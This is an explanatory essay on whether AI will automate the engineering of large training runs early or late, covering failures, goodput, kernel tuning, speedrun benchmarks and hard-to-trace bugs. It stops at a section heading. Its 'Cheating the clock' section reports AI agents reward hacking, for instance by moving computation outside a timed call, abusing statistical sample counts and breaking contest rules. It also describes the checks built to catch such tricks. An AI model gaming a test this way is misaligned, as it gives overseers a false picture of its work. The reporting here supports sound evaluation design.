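# Will AI automate the engineering of large training runs early or late?

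## What large-run engineers do, and what early and late mean

Training a large language model means running trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. One chip would need centuries for this, so AI companies spread the job over thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which work in sync for weeks. Such a job is called a large run, and the one that produces a company's next main model is its flagship run. Infrastructure engineering is the work of making a large run fast, keeping it running and finding out why it fails.

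Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over the engineering of large training runs. Some expect it early, because speed and uptime can be measured and AI can try thousands of ways to improve them. Others expect it late, because the costliest failures are rare, companies keep the records of them private, and a mistake on a flagship run is expensive. Judging between these views requires knowing what the engineers do day to day.

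### How a large run works

Reflection, an AI company, trained its model Beam on 6,144 GPUs. The main phase of training lasted 21.9 days and covered 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The run was modest by current standards. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for its Llama 3 model in 2024, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes the company's later training on a cluster six times as large, housed in several neighbouring buildings.

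A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it across many. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. A group of chips that holds one whole copy of the model is called a replica, and in data parallelism many replicas work at the same time, each on different text. Chips that share a layer exchange results constantly, so engineers put them in the same server or rack. Replicas exchange results once per step, so they can be further apart. This matters in Meta's cluster, where the delay between buildings is about 30 times the delay within a rack.

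In each step, every replica reads its own batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would have improved its predictions. The replicas add up their gradients, and every chip applies the total to its share of the parameters. At Meta's largest scale, a step takes about 20 seconds. No replica can start the next step until the sum is complete, because otherwise the replicas' parameters would diverge. So the run goes at the pace of its slowest machine, which engineers call a straggler, and in the usual design one failed chip stops all the others.

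Engineers regularly save checkpoints so that a run can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains the parameters, the training algorithm's internal state and the run's position in the data. After a failure, software has to detect the stop, shut down whatever is still running, find a replacement machine, reconnect all the chips and load the last checkpoint. The run then repeats the steps taken since that checkpoint, which average 15 minutes of work if engineers save every half hour. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but can slow the run.

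Beam's run restarted this way 103 times. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. After that step, the run took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of full speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. A typical restart therefore took about an hour, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had finished speeding up.

### Measuring speed and lost time

Engineers measure speed as throughput, the amount of training work per second, which they usually count in tokens. Throughput alone does not show how much faster the same chips could go. For that they use model FLOPs utilization (MFU), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, gives the formula, which in words is:

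MFU = operations per second that the model needs ÷ peak operations per second of all the chips together

Beam's tokens per second can be calculated from its MFU. By a common approximation, training on one token takes six operations for every parameter the token passes through. Each token passes through 23.4 billion of Beam's 501 billion parameters, so training on it takes about 140 billion operations. Each GPU has a peak rate of 2,250 trillion operations per second, and the run's MFU at steady speed was 21%. Each GPU therefore processed about 3,400 tokens per second, and the whole run about 20 million.

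At 20 million tokens a second, training on 23.8 trillion tokens would take a little over 13 days, but the run took almost 22. Most of the extra time was lost to failures, restarts and the slow return to full speed after each restart. Reflection also used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days.

Engineers measure this kind of loss with the effective training time ratio, the share of wall-clock time spent on progress that isn't later lost. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports a ratio of 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Reflection calls the same quantity goodput and reports 77.0% for Beam's whole run and 92.3% for its last stretch, after engineers relaunched the job with a batch of fixes.

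The two ratios can change independently. A restarted run makes slow progress while it climbs back to full speed, so the climb does not affect Beam's effective training time ratio, but it lowers average MFU from 21% to 18%. An engineer or an AI told to raise one of these numbers would not necessarily shorten the run.

### The arithmetic of scale

Meta's Llama 3 run had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, or one per chip every six years or so. At that rate, a run on N chips stops every 50,000/N hours, which is about every three hours with 16,384 chips and every half hour with 100,000. The same rule applies to other parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that carries data between chips, cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, link failures would stop a run on 100,000 GPUs in under half an hour.

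The share of time lost is roughly the recovery time divided by the time between failures. If recovery takes 10 minutes, a run that fails every three hours loses between 5% and 6% of its time, and one that fails every half hour loses a third. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found a failure every 18 minutes and recovery times of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. Recovery also gets slower as runs grow. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

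Meta's newer design no longer stops the whole run when a chip breaks. Only the replica with the broken chip goes offline, and it rejoins later while the others keep training. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. Much infrastructure engineering similarly involves changing the design so that a certain kind of failure matters less and people never have to handle most instances of it.

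### Four jobs

It helps to divide infrastructure engineering into four jobs, since AI may well take them over at different times.

Engineers raise throughput largely by finding places where chips sit idle. In Beam's run, a small routine that rescales numbers between layers was occupying so much of each GPU that the routines for sending data had to wait. Reflection's engineers swapped it for another version, which shortened each step by 10%. Such changes give quick feedback because engineers can see whether the step got shorter. But settings that work best in small tests often do poorly at full scale, as Wan and colleagues note, so engineers keep tuning during the run. Over three months, 17% of the incidents ByteDance recorded across its training jobs were restarts that its own staff ordered to change code or data.

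Recovering from faults means resuming the run while losing as little as possible. Much of this is preparation. For example, Reflection gave Beam's run only 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and used the other two for less urgent work until the run needed them.

A training run can recover without anyone knowing what went wrong. ByteDance's system removes every suspect machine and restarts, even if most of them are healthy, because thousands of idle GPUs cost more than a few wrongly removed servers. In one case a job hung, and the software compared what each machine was doing, removed a group of six and restarted with spares. The run had already recovered when several days of background testing showed that two of the six had defective processor cores.

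Diagnosis, finding the cause of a failure, is hard partly because different causes can produce the same symptom. Wan and colleagues sorted a month of incidents in ByteDance's largest jobs and counted 62 cases in which a program accessed memory it should not have. Hardware or system software caused 21 of them, and the engineers' own code caused 41. Stragglers, machines that run slower than the rest, are hard to identify because all the other machines wait for them, so the readings from every machine drop together. To find a straggler, software at Meta looks for the GPU that spends the least time in the shared exchange of data, because the last GPU to arrive does not have to wait for the others.

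The worst case is silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. A chip that occasionally gets a multiplication wrong keeps working, and because the replicas add up their gradients at every step, its error goes into all of them at once. By the time anyone sees the model getting worse, every copy is equally bad and there is no sign of which machine caused it. In one such case, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines because the error was intermittent.

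Engineers also operate the hardware. They test machines and grade their health, install new firmware, replace parts, and look after power and cooling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that automated maintenance interrupted the run at least once a day. Throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat, and the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or started at once. Some of this work is physical. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) can work out that a cable is bad and order a new one, but a person or a robot has to plug it in.

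People who disagree about when AI will automate large-run engineering often have different jobs in mind. Those who expect it early point mostly to throughput and recovery, where engineers can measure the result in minutes, while those who expect it late point mostly to diagnosis, especially of silent data corruption. Both could be right about the jobs they describe, in which case any single date for automating "infrastructure engineering" would be wrong.

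### A task list for AI research

To predict which kinds of work AI will automate first, we need a list of the kinds of work. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposed one in June 2026. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and is named after a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. The researchers were worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or scores on coding tests. With a list of tasks, forecasters can check which parts of the job a better score covers.

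The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) labels decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The paper uses the list to sort the work that OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents. Large runs belong mainly to "run", which Epoch AI splits into three parts. Monitoring runs means watching them in progress, catching problems and getting them working properly again. Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters "healthy, well-utilized, and quickly recoverable". The third part covers serving finished models to users.

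Each task also has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, with a lookup or some polishing, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
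| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and the list a first attempt. Applying them to large runs raises two further difficulties. First, the four jobs do not match Epoch AI's headings exactly. Recovery falls under both monitoring and hardware operations, diagnosis is needed wherever something has broken, and writing faster code for a run looks more like "build" than "run". Second, the scale measures what AI does, but much of the automation in large runs is ordinary software with no AI in it. If a script restarts the job every time without human help, restarting is fully automatic, but AI still scores 0 for it.

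Still, the paper has a useful working rule, which is to try to split any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. By that rule, diagnosis and throughput should be separate entries.

### Early and late

"Early" and "late" refer to the order in which AI takes over the tasks of AI research, not to dates. Infrastructure engineering is automated early if AI takes it over before most other tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run or working out what the results mean, and late if it is among the last. Two people might both expect AI to run flagship training jobs by 2029 and still disagree about whether that is early, because one thinks AI will have been choosing the experiments for two years by then and the other thinks people will still be choosing them. The order also determines whether engineers become the bottleneck while the work around them speeds up.

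Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as taking over. At rating 4 a person still supervises and approves the work, while at rating 5 hardly anyone is involved. Infrastructure engineering might reach 4 before most research tasks do but reach 5 after them, in which case the early and the late forecaster could each claim to have been right.

Software can handle most incidents in a training run without removing the need for engineers. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, and only three interruptions of any kind needed significant manual work. Measured by incidents, automation was more than 99% complete in 2024. But those three failures amount to one every 18 days on average, and because nobody can predict when one will happen, Meta has to keep people ready who can deal with what the software can't. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000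 chips would have such a failure about every three days.

Incidents also differ in how much work they take. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent data corruption caused 37 of them. Engineers traced those 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. Software that handled the other 641 interruptions perfectly would still have left those investigations to people.

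## The case for early automation from measurable speed

The case for early automation rests mainly on throughput, which a program can measure without anyone having to judge the result. In its strongest form, the argument begins with tools engineers already have. Profilers, which record how long each operation takes, show where a training step loses time, and tests show whether a rewritten routine still gives the right answer. A trial on one machine takes minutes, so an AI agent can run hundreds in a week. Even a small gain is worth a lot on a flagship run. On this argument, AI should learn to speed up training well before it learns to choose research questions, where feedback takes months and experts disagree about what it means.

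An assessment by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, supports the assumption about feedback. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.1 "especially strong at tasks with clear, continuous success metrics", and Anthropic printed the assessment in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. METR was describing AI research in general, and this reconstruction of the argument extends its judgment to large runs.

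The value of a small speedup is easy to estimate. Beam's run used about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so finishing 1% sooner would have saved about 32,000. A run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 216 million GPU-hours, and 1% of that is worth about $6.5 million at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. A ten-minute trial on a machine with eight GPUs costs about $4 at the same price. An agent could therefore fail more than a million times and still break even by finding one 1% improvement, not counting the cost of the agent itself.

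### Turning speed into a reward

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes, with no person judging the work. Kernels are a natural place to use one. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and most of the arithmetic in a training step happens inside kernels. A company could train a model to write faster ones like this:

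1. The model receives an existing kernel, a description of the chip and some profiler output, and proposes a new version.
2. A test program runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the attempt scores zero.
3. The program times the new version, repeating the measurement to average out noise.
4. A formula converts the time into a score.
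5. A learning algorithm updates the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to do what the high-scoring attempts did.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one kernel. The first gives wrong results and the second is no faster than the original, so both score 0. The other two score 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so the algorithm makes the choices behind the last two attempts more likely and those behind the first two less likely. Repeating this over thousands of kernels should teach the model to write fast code for kernels it wasn't trained on.

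The same score can also guide a search that leaves the model unchanged. In this kind of search, a program keeps the fastest versions found so far and prompts the model to improve on them.

OpenAI gives an example of a scoring formula in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In its NanoGPT test, an agent gets one H100 GPU and has to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as it can. The score is:

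score = clamp((baseline time − trial time) / baseline time, 0, 1)

The clamp keeps the score between 0 and 1, so an attempt slower than the baseline gets 0. A score of 1 would mean training the model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes 27.62% of the baseline time and is about 3.6 times as fast. Each doubling of speed adds less to the score than the one before. Doubling the baseline speed raises the score from 0 to 50%, but doubling the speed of the best human solution would add only about 14 percentage points. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score can therefore mean a large difference in speed.

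A faster kernel helps the whole run only as far as the run spends time on it. Suppose a kernel takes 20% of each step and becomes twice as fast. It now takes 10% of the old step time, everything else still takes 80%, and the new step is 90% as long as the old one. The run completes 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as many steps per hour, a speed-up of 11%. In general:

speed-up of the step = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

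Here p is the kernel's original share of the step time and s is how many times faster the kernel has become. If p is 20%, even an infinitely fast kernel would speed up the step by only 25%.

The formula applies only when nothing else happens while the kernel runs. In a large run, chips often compute and send data at the same time, and if the sending takes longer, a faster kernel only leaves the chip idle for longer. Timing a kernel on its own can also miss a delay it causes, as it would have with Beam's rescaling routine, which was holding up the sending of data. Timing a whole step is a better test, but each trial then needs enough machines to run a realistic step.

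### Results on kernels and small training runs

Google was already using speed-ups written by AI in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent had Gemini models propose changes to a program, scored each version automatically and gave the best ones back to the models as starting points. It found a better rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported that the rule made the matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula above, those figures fit a kernel that took about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres.

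A 1% gain is modest, but specialists had already tuned that code, and Google DeepMind said that days of automated experiments had replaced months of engineering. It is hard to say how much such cases prove. In a July 2026 post on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR cautions that the gains are difficult to compare with human effort and that companies mostly report successes. Outsiders would not know if AlphaEvolve had spent as long on fifty other kernels without improving them.

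OpenAI now tests whether a model can write fast kernels before releasing it. In KernelGen 1P, an agent has to write a working kernel for OpenAI's own hardware and then make it faster than a baseline. The agent gets a development environment, reference material, and tests of correctness and speed. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra performed strongly. This is better evidence of skill than a similar result on widely used hardware, because little code for a company's in-house chips should be public. Unless OpenAI trained Astra on its internal code, the model had to work largely from documentation and measurements. Astra also beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the NanoGPT test.

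Anthropic has stopped running its own tests of this kind. The system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists a kernels task and a language-model training task in Anthropic's research suite. By the time of Mythos 5.1, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company no longer gave the scores much weight.

But the models that passed those tests are still not replacements for engineers. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work and concluded that it was not close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion. These findings weaken the case for inferring early automation of the whole job from test scores, although they cover all of Anthropic's research and engineering, not only the work of making runs faster.

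Models have continued to improve on speed tests. METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a cost-limited version of a public contest. In November 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of this test.

METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic trained its models on tasks similar to those in the test. That would make the test a worse measure of general research ability, but it would support the early view, which holds that companies can train models to do well at any task a program can time.

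### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public contest behind these tests, the NanoGPT speedrun, is the best open record of people and AI working on the same speed problem. Contestants compete to train a language model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not trained on, falls to 3.28. The model has 124 million parameters, about one four-thousandth as many as Beam.

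METR (2026) reviewed the contest's history up to March 2026. Over 22 months, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR sorted the records by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If large runs are similar, an AI that reliably applied known techniques would achieve most of the available speed-up without inventing anything.

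Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Most recent human records were no deeper, however, and four cases are too few for a comparison. One of the four shows an advantage of machine search. An agent called Station found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug human contestants had missed for months.

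*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a larger sample of 153 attempts with 18 models on a version of the speedrun. Each attempt had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents received a training script that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. The human record was 2,600 steps, and an agent's result can be expressed as the share of that 690-step gap it closed. The table shows the best attempts by five of the models, taken from Prime Intellect's results page, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

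| Model | Steps needed | Share of gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 213 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 averaged one experiment every 15 minutes for more than a week, the pace that the case for early automation relies on. But the number of experiments doesn't explain how the models ranked, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than Fable 5 and closed less than half as much of the gap. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same good ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected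 ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

Some of the differences in the table are partly due to luck. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued only the best one after a day. At that point, two attempts by the same model typically differed by 54 steps. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps after the first day, so most of its final lead came from the extra days.

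Prime Intellect also scored only the number of training steps, not the time per step, and a run's duration is the product of the two. A method that needs 17% fewer steps, as Fable 5's did, saves almost no time if it makes each step 20% longer. Most of the winning changes were to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and optimizer design is more research than infrastructure engineering. The results are good evidence that agents can improve a measured quantity by themselves for days, but weaker evidence that they can make a cluster faster.

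Agents have done less well on tests that do use a clock. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test from the AI company Intology that gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. They had far less time than the people, so the result doesn't show who is better per hour. But it does suggest that quick trials alone don't make up for months of accumulated ideas.

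### Cheating the clock

A model that learns from a timing test learns whatever raises its score, and faking speed can be easier than achieving it. Raising the measured score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. A typical timing test starts a clock, calls the kernel and stops the clock. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got around such a test by moving computation outside the timed call. The chip still did the work, so this would save no time in a real run.

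OpenAI names several other shortcuts an agent could take that KernelGen 1P has to rule out, which are doing the work on the server's CPU, tampering with the measurement, and writing code that works only on the test's cases. Agents can also cheat with statistics, because the final loss of a training run varies with its random starting point, and a recipe that usually just misses the target will sometimes hit it. In Prime Intellect's early experiments, some models exploited this by abusing the number of samples in the statistical test.

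Prime Intellect's later experiments show that stricter checks can work. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from starting points that it could not change. A program that it could not edit then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly under the official target. A recipe with no real advantage had about one chance in a thousand of passing. A separate language model also audited every attempt each hour. Prime Intellect turned it off after it had written hundreds of reports without finding any cheating.

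Even strict checks become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. If an agent submitted 500 worthless recipes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one would be accepted is about 40%. Over a long search, the checks have to become stricter or the winners have to pass a second test on fresh data. People have also had to enforce rules that programs did not. In an earlier set of speedruns, Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes because the agents had broken the rules.

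Fake gains in throughput are easier to detect than fake gains in many other rewards. If an agent fakes a speed-up, the steps won't get any shorter when someone uses the code in a real run. A company might waste some effort on fake gains, but it probably wouldn't believe in them for long. Shortcuts that do make the steps shorter but harm the model are more dangerous.

### Numerical errors that appear late

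A kernel can become faster by being less exact. Chips round the result of almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Faster kernels usually change the order, so a test has to allow some tolerance in the output. An agent rewarded for speed has an incentive to use all of that tolerance, for example by storing intermediate results with fewer digits.

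A kernel's small numerical errors matter more over a long run if they don't cancel out. At 20 seconds per step, a 90-day run has about 390,000 steps. If a kernel introduces an error of one part in a million at each step, and the errors are as often up as down, they mostly cancel and the typical total is about 0.06%. If they always go in the same direction and nothing corrects them, they compound to almost 50%. The second figure is an extreme, because later gradients in real training respond to the errors and correct some of them. But a test that runs the kernel once would score both kinds of error the same.

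Some errors also depend on the model's internal values, which change during training. A kernel that handles typical early values may fail weeks later, when a few values become very large. These failures can't show up in the speedrun, which lasts less than two minutes. When the loss starts to rise, engineers have to work out whether the kernel, the data or a faulty chip is responsible.

Better tests can catch part of the problem. Engineers could compare a new kernel with a slow, high-precision version and check that its errors aren't biased in one direction. They could also load checkpoints from late in an earlier run and test the kernel on the values it would meet there. These tests take little enough compute that an agent could run them on every candidate. The checkpoint test works less well when the next model has a new design, since no late checkpoints of that design exist yet.

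Google DeepMind tested a kernel that AlphaEvolve had sped up for use in finished models by comparing outputs on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs, which is a stronger check than testing. Because AI did the optimising but people did the final check, this case corresponds to a 4 rather than a 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

### From one machine to thousands

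All the tests described so far use at most one machine, and much of what slows down a large run does not occur on one machine. OpenAI's NanoGPT test uses a single GPU, so there are no other chips to exchange data with and no slower chips to wait for. The public speedrun uses eight GPUs inside one server, where connections are far faster than those between Meta's buildings. OpenAI does not take the NanoGPT result to show that Astra can "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

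Some small-scale discoveries transfer to larger models. Contestants in the speedrun invented the Muon optimizer, which the developers of two much larger models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, later adopted. But METR also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gains in training efficiency have come from innovations that help more as models grow. Small contests are poorly suited to finding those innovations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the speedrun as a record of algorithmic progress, lists the same weakness. The problem is probably worse for infrastructure, because the extra machines in a larger run add new kinds of delay as well as more arithmetic.

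Trials at full scale are also expensive. Ten minutes on eight GPUs uses 1.3 GPU-hours, while ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs uses almost 17,000, which costs $50,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Ten minutes is also too short, because Beam's run regained speed so slowly after a restart that a ten-minute trial would mostly have measured the warm-up. A longer trial on 100,000 GPUs would probably run into a failure.

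The measurements are also noisy. The daily swing alone in the throughput of Meta's Llama 3 run was at least 1%. Suppose repeated measurements of the same setup have a standard deviation of 1%. To detect a 1% improvement with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), an agent would need about eight trials of the old version and eight of the new. If each trial takes an hour on Beam's 6,144 GPUs, the comparison uses about 98,000 GPU-hours to detect an improvement that would save about 32,000.

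Engineers can avoid most of that cost by testing during the run itself, since the steps in a trial still train the model. They then pay only for the restarts, but any mistake in the new code could affect the flagship model. The tests that AI does well on provide much cheaper feedback. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that much AI research happens with sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide. It still rated the model below experts in the judgement that such work requires.

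### Simulation and staged trials

Defenders of the early view can reply that an agent could do most of its searching in a simulator instead of running thousands of trials at full scale. AlphaEvolve found its scheduling rule this way. Google DeepMind scored candidate rules on a simulation of its data centres, built from records of past workloads, and measurements after deployment matched the predicted gain. A simulator for a training run would combine measured kernel times with a model of the network to predict how long a step takes. It could compare thousands of ways of dividing a model among chips in the time one real trial takes.

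A simulator's predictions are only as accurate as its model of what slows the run down. Job scheduling suits simulation because the records contain the main facts, such as how much memory each job needs. A large run can lose time to things that nobody thought to include, like chips slowing in the midday heat. An agent that optimises against a simulator will also tend to find the simulator's mistakes, since a setup can score well by looking fast only because the simulator leaves something out. This is reward hacking again, though here the agent doesn't have to do anything that looks like cheating.

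Staged trials deal with this by testing fewer candidates at each larger scale. An agent preparing for a run like Beam's might proceed like this:

| Stage | Candidates | GPUs per trial | Length of trial | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1,000 | 8 | 10 minutes | 1,300 |
| Part of the cluster | 50 | 512 | 30 minutes | 12,800 |
| Full scale | 3 | 6,144 | 1 hour | 18,400 |

The search uses about 32,500 GPU-hours in total, roughly 1% of Beam's run, so it recovers the compute it uses if it makes the run slightly more than 1% faster. The share is smaller for larger runs. With 100,000 GPUs in the last stage and a 90-day run, the whole search uses about 0.15% of the run's compute. Three one-hour trials are too noisy to confirm a 1% gain, but they can confirm a 5% gain and reveal a change that fails badly at full scale.

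Staging discards any change that helps only at large scale. A better way of exchanging gradients between buildings, for example, would show no benefit on eight GPUs and would never reach the second stage. Someone has to decide which ideas should skip the small trials, and with so little data, that decision depends on understanding how the cluster behaves. Agents may acquire that understanding, but they won't get it from timing code on one machine.

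The argument from measurable speed is therefore much stronger for some throughput work than for the rest. Writing and tuning kernels is close to the ideal case, because trials cost a few dollars and models already do well on the tests. Tuning a whole cluster has an equally clear measure of success, but each measurement can take thousands of GPU-hours. Under Epoch AI's rule about splitting tasks, these should be two entries, and the evidence for early automation applies mostly to kernel work.

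## The case for late automation from rare and hard-to-trace failures

The case for late automation starts from the fact that diagnosing a failure often produces no score. Kernel tuning suits AI better because each trial produces one within minutes. The failures that take engineers longest to trace are also rare, so an AI agent has few to learn from. Symptoms appear long after the fault, often on other machines. Different causes can produce similar symptoms, and a correct diagnosis may take days to confirm or may never be confirmed. A company can't easily use verifiable rewards to train AI on such work, because a program that grades a diagnosis has to know the right answer. On this argument, AI will write fast kernels, restart failed jobs and perhaps choose experiments while people are still tracing the worst failures by hand.

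Nobody appears to have argued this whole position in print. Its parts come from engineers' accounts of particular failures and from AI researchers' general doubts about what models can learn.

### Symptoms far from their causes

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at ByteDance whose symptom appeared very far from its cause. A run on about a thousand GPUs was training a model on images and text. After more than 3,000 steps, an abnormal gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, set off an alarm. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run with features switched off and kernels swapped, but made no progress.

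The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It was in the kernel that computes updates to the embedding table, where the model stores a list of numbers for each token. When a batch contained an unusual pattern of tokens, the kernel corrupted a few rows of the table on one GPU. At step 3,080 the run's loss was still identical to that of a correct run. At step 3,081 the two differed by 0.00001, on a loss of about 4.5. The model then read the corrupted rows, and the error spread to the GPUs that shared the layer and on through later layers. By the time the loss curves visibly separated, most GPUs held wrong numbers.

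Tracing the alarm to its cause was hard because many other faults could have set it off. Zhou and colleagues list mistakes in dividing the model among chips, transfers that reuse old data, faulty hardware, and data loaders that supply batches in the wrong order. The alarm could also have been false, since training produces plenty of harmless numerical variation.

### The GPT-4.5 bug

OpenAI had a similar problem while training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in early 2025. That April, it published a recorded discussion of the run between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three staff members. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a written summary, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, described the bug.

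One symptom was an occasional crash, once every hundred or every thousand steps according to *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the recording. The speaker called this "very easy to dismiss". If a step took 20 seconds, as at Meta, and recovery took 10 minutes, a crash every thousand steps would take up only about 3% of the run's time. But the team did not want to leave an unexplained fault in the run. The team also had other open bugs whose symptoms looked unrelated, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording.

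A rare crash could come from a hardware fault, corruption, a mistake in the machine learning or a race condition in OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI had built tools to tell these apart. The engineers voted on their hypotheses. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, a company column produced with AI help, the team first suspected its own more complex kernels. This was a sensible guess because OpenAI ran most operations with kernels in Triton, a language for writing GPU code, and fewer people have had the chance to find bugs in complicated code that only one company uses.

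The hypothesis that turned out to be right got the fewest votes. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library that many companies build their training software on. A bug there seemed unlikely because OpenAI used PyTorch's ready-made operations only in corner cases where they mattered little, and because the function was simple and so widely used that someone should have found any bug long before. But OpenAI's programs reached a faulty code path that hardly anyone else's did. On that path, according to Hamamoto, certain patterns of data made the function access the wrong part of memory.

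PyTorch's debugging guide explains how one memory-access bug can look like several. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in blocks larger than it needs. A stray access often lands inside a block the program already owns, so nothing crashes but the numbers may be wrong. At other times it lands outside and stops the run, though not always at the same place in the code. A team could easily record these failures as separate bugs.

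Several symptoms together should have made a single strange cause more plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers give a bug in the sum function a 1% chance and each of three ordinary bugs a 20% chance. If the three symptoms need three separate ordinary bugs, the chance of having all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, slightly less than the chance of the sum function bug, which would explain all three symptoms. An engineer who looks at only one symptom would still think an ordinary bug 20 times as likely as the sum function bug.

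An engineer eventually found the bug by reading through the code path by path and noticing that the run used a path most people never reach. The team confirmed the diagnosis by shipping a fix and watching what happened. According to Deciphr AI's notes, that fix resolved all the outstanding bugs, including those whose symptoms had seemed distinct.

To find this bug, an AI agent would have needed the crash records for the whole run to notice that the problems might share a cause. It would also have needed the source code of both OpenAI's training program and PyTorch, and the persistence to keep reading code that experienced engineers considered safe. Once it suspected a line, it could have written a small test that fed the function the same kind of input. PyTorch has two settings that make illegal memory accesses repeatable, one of which turns off the oversized blocks, so the test might have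 confirmed the bug in minutes. If the test didn't trigger the error, the agent would have needed permission to change the code of a flagship run and then wait to see whether the problems stopped.

### Why a diagnosis is hard to score

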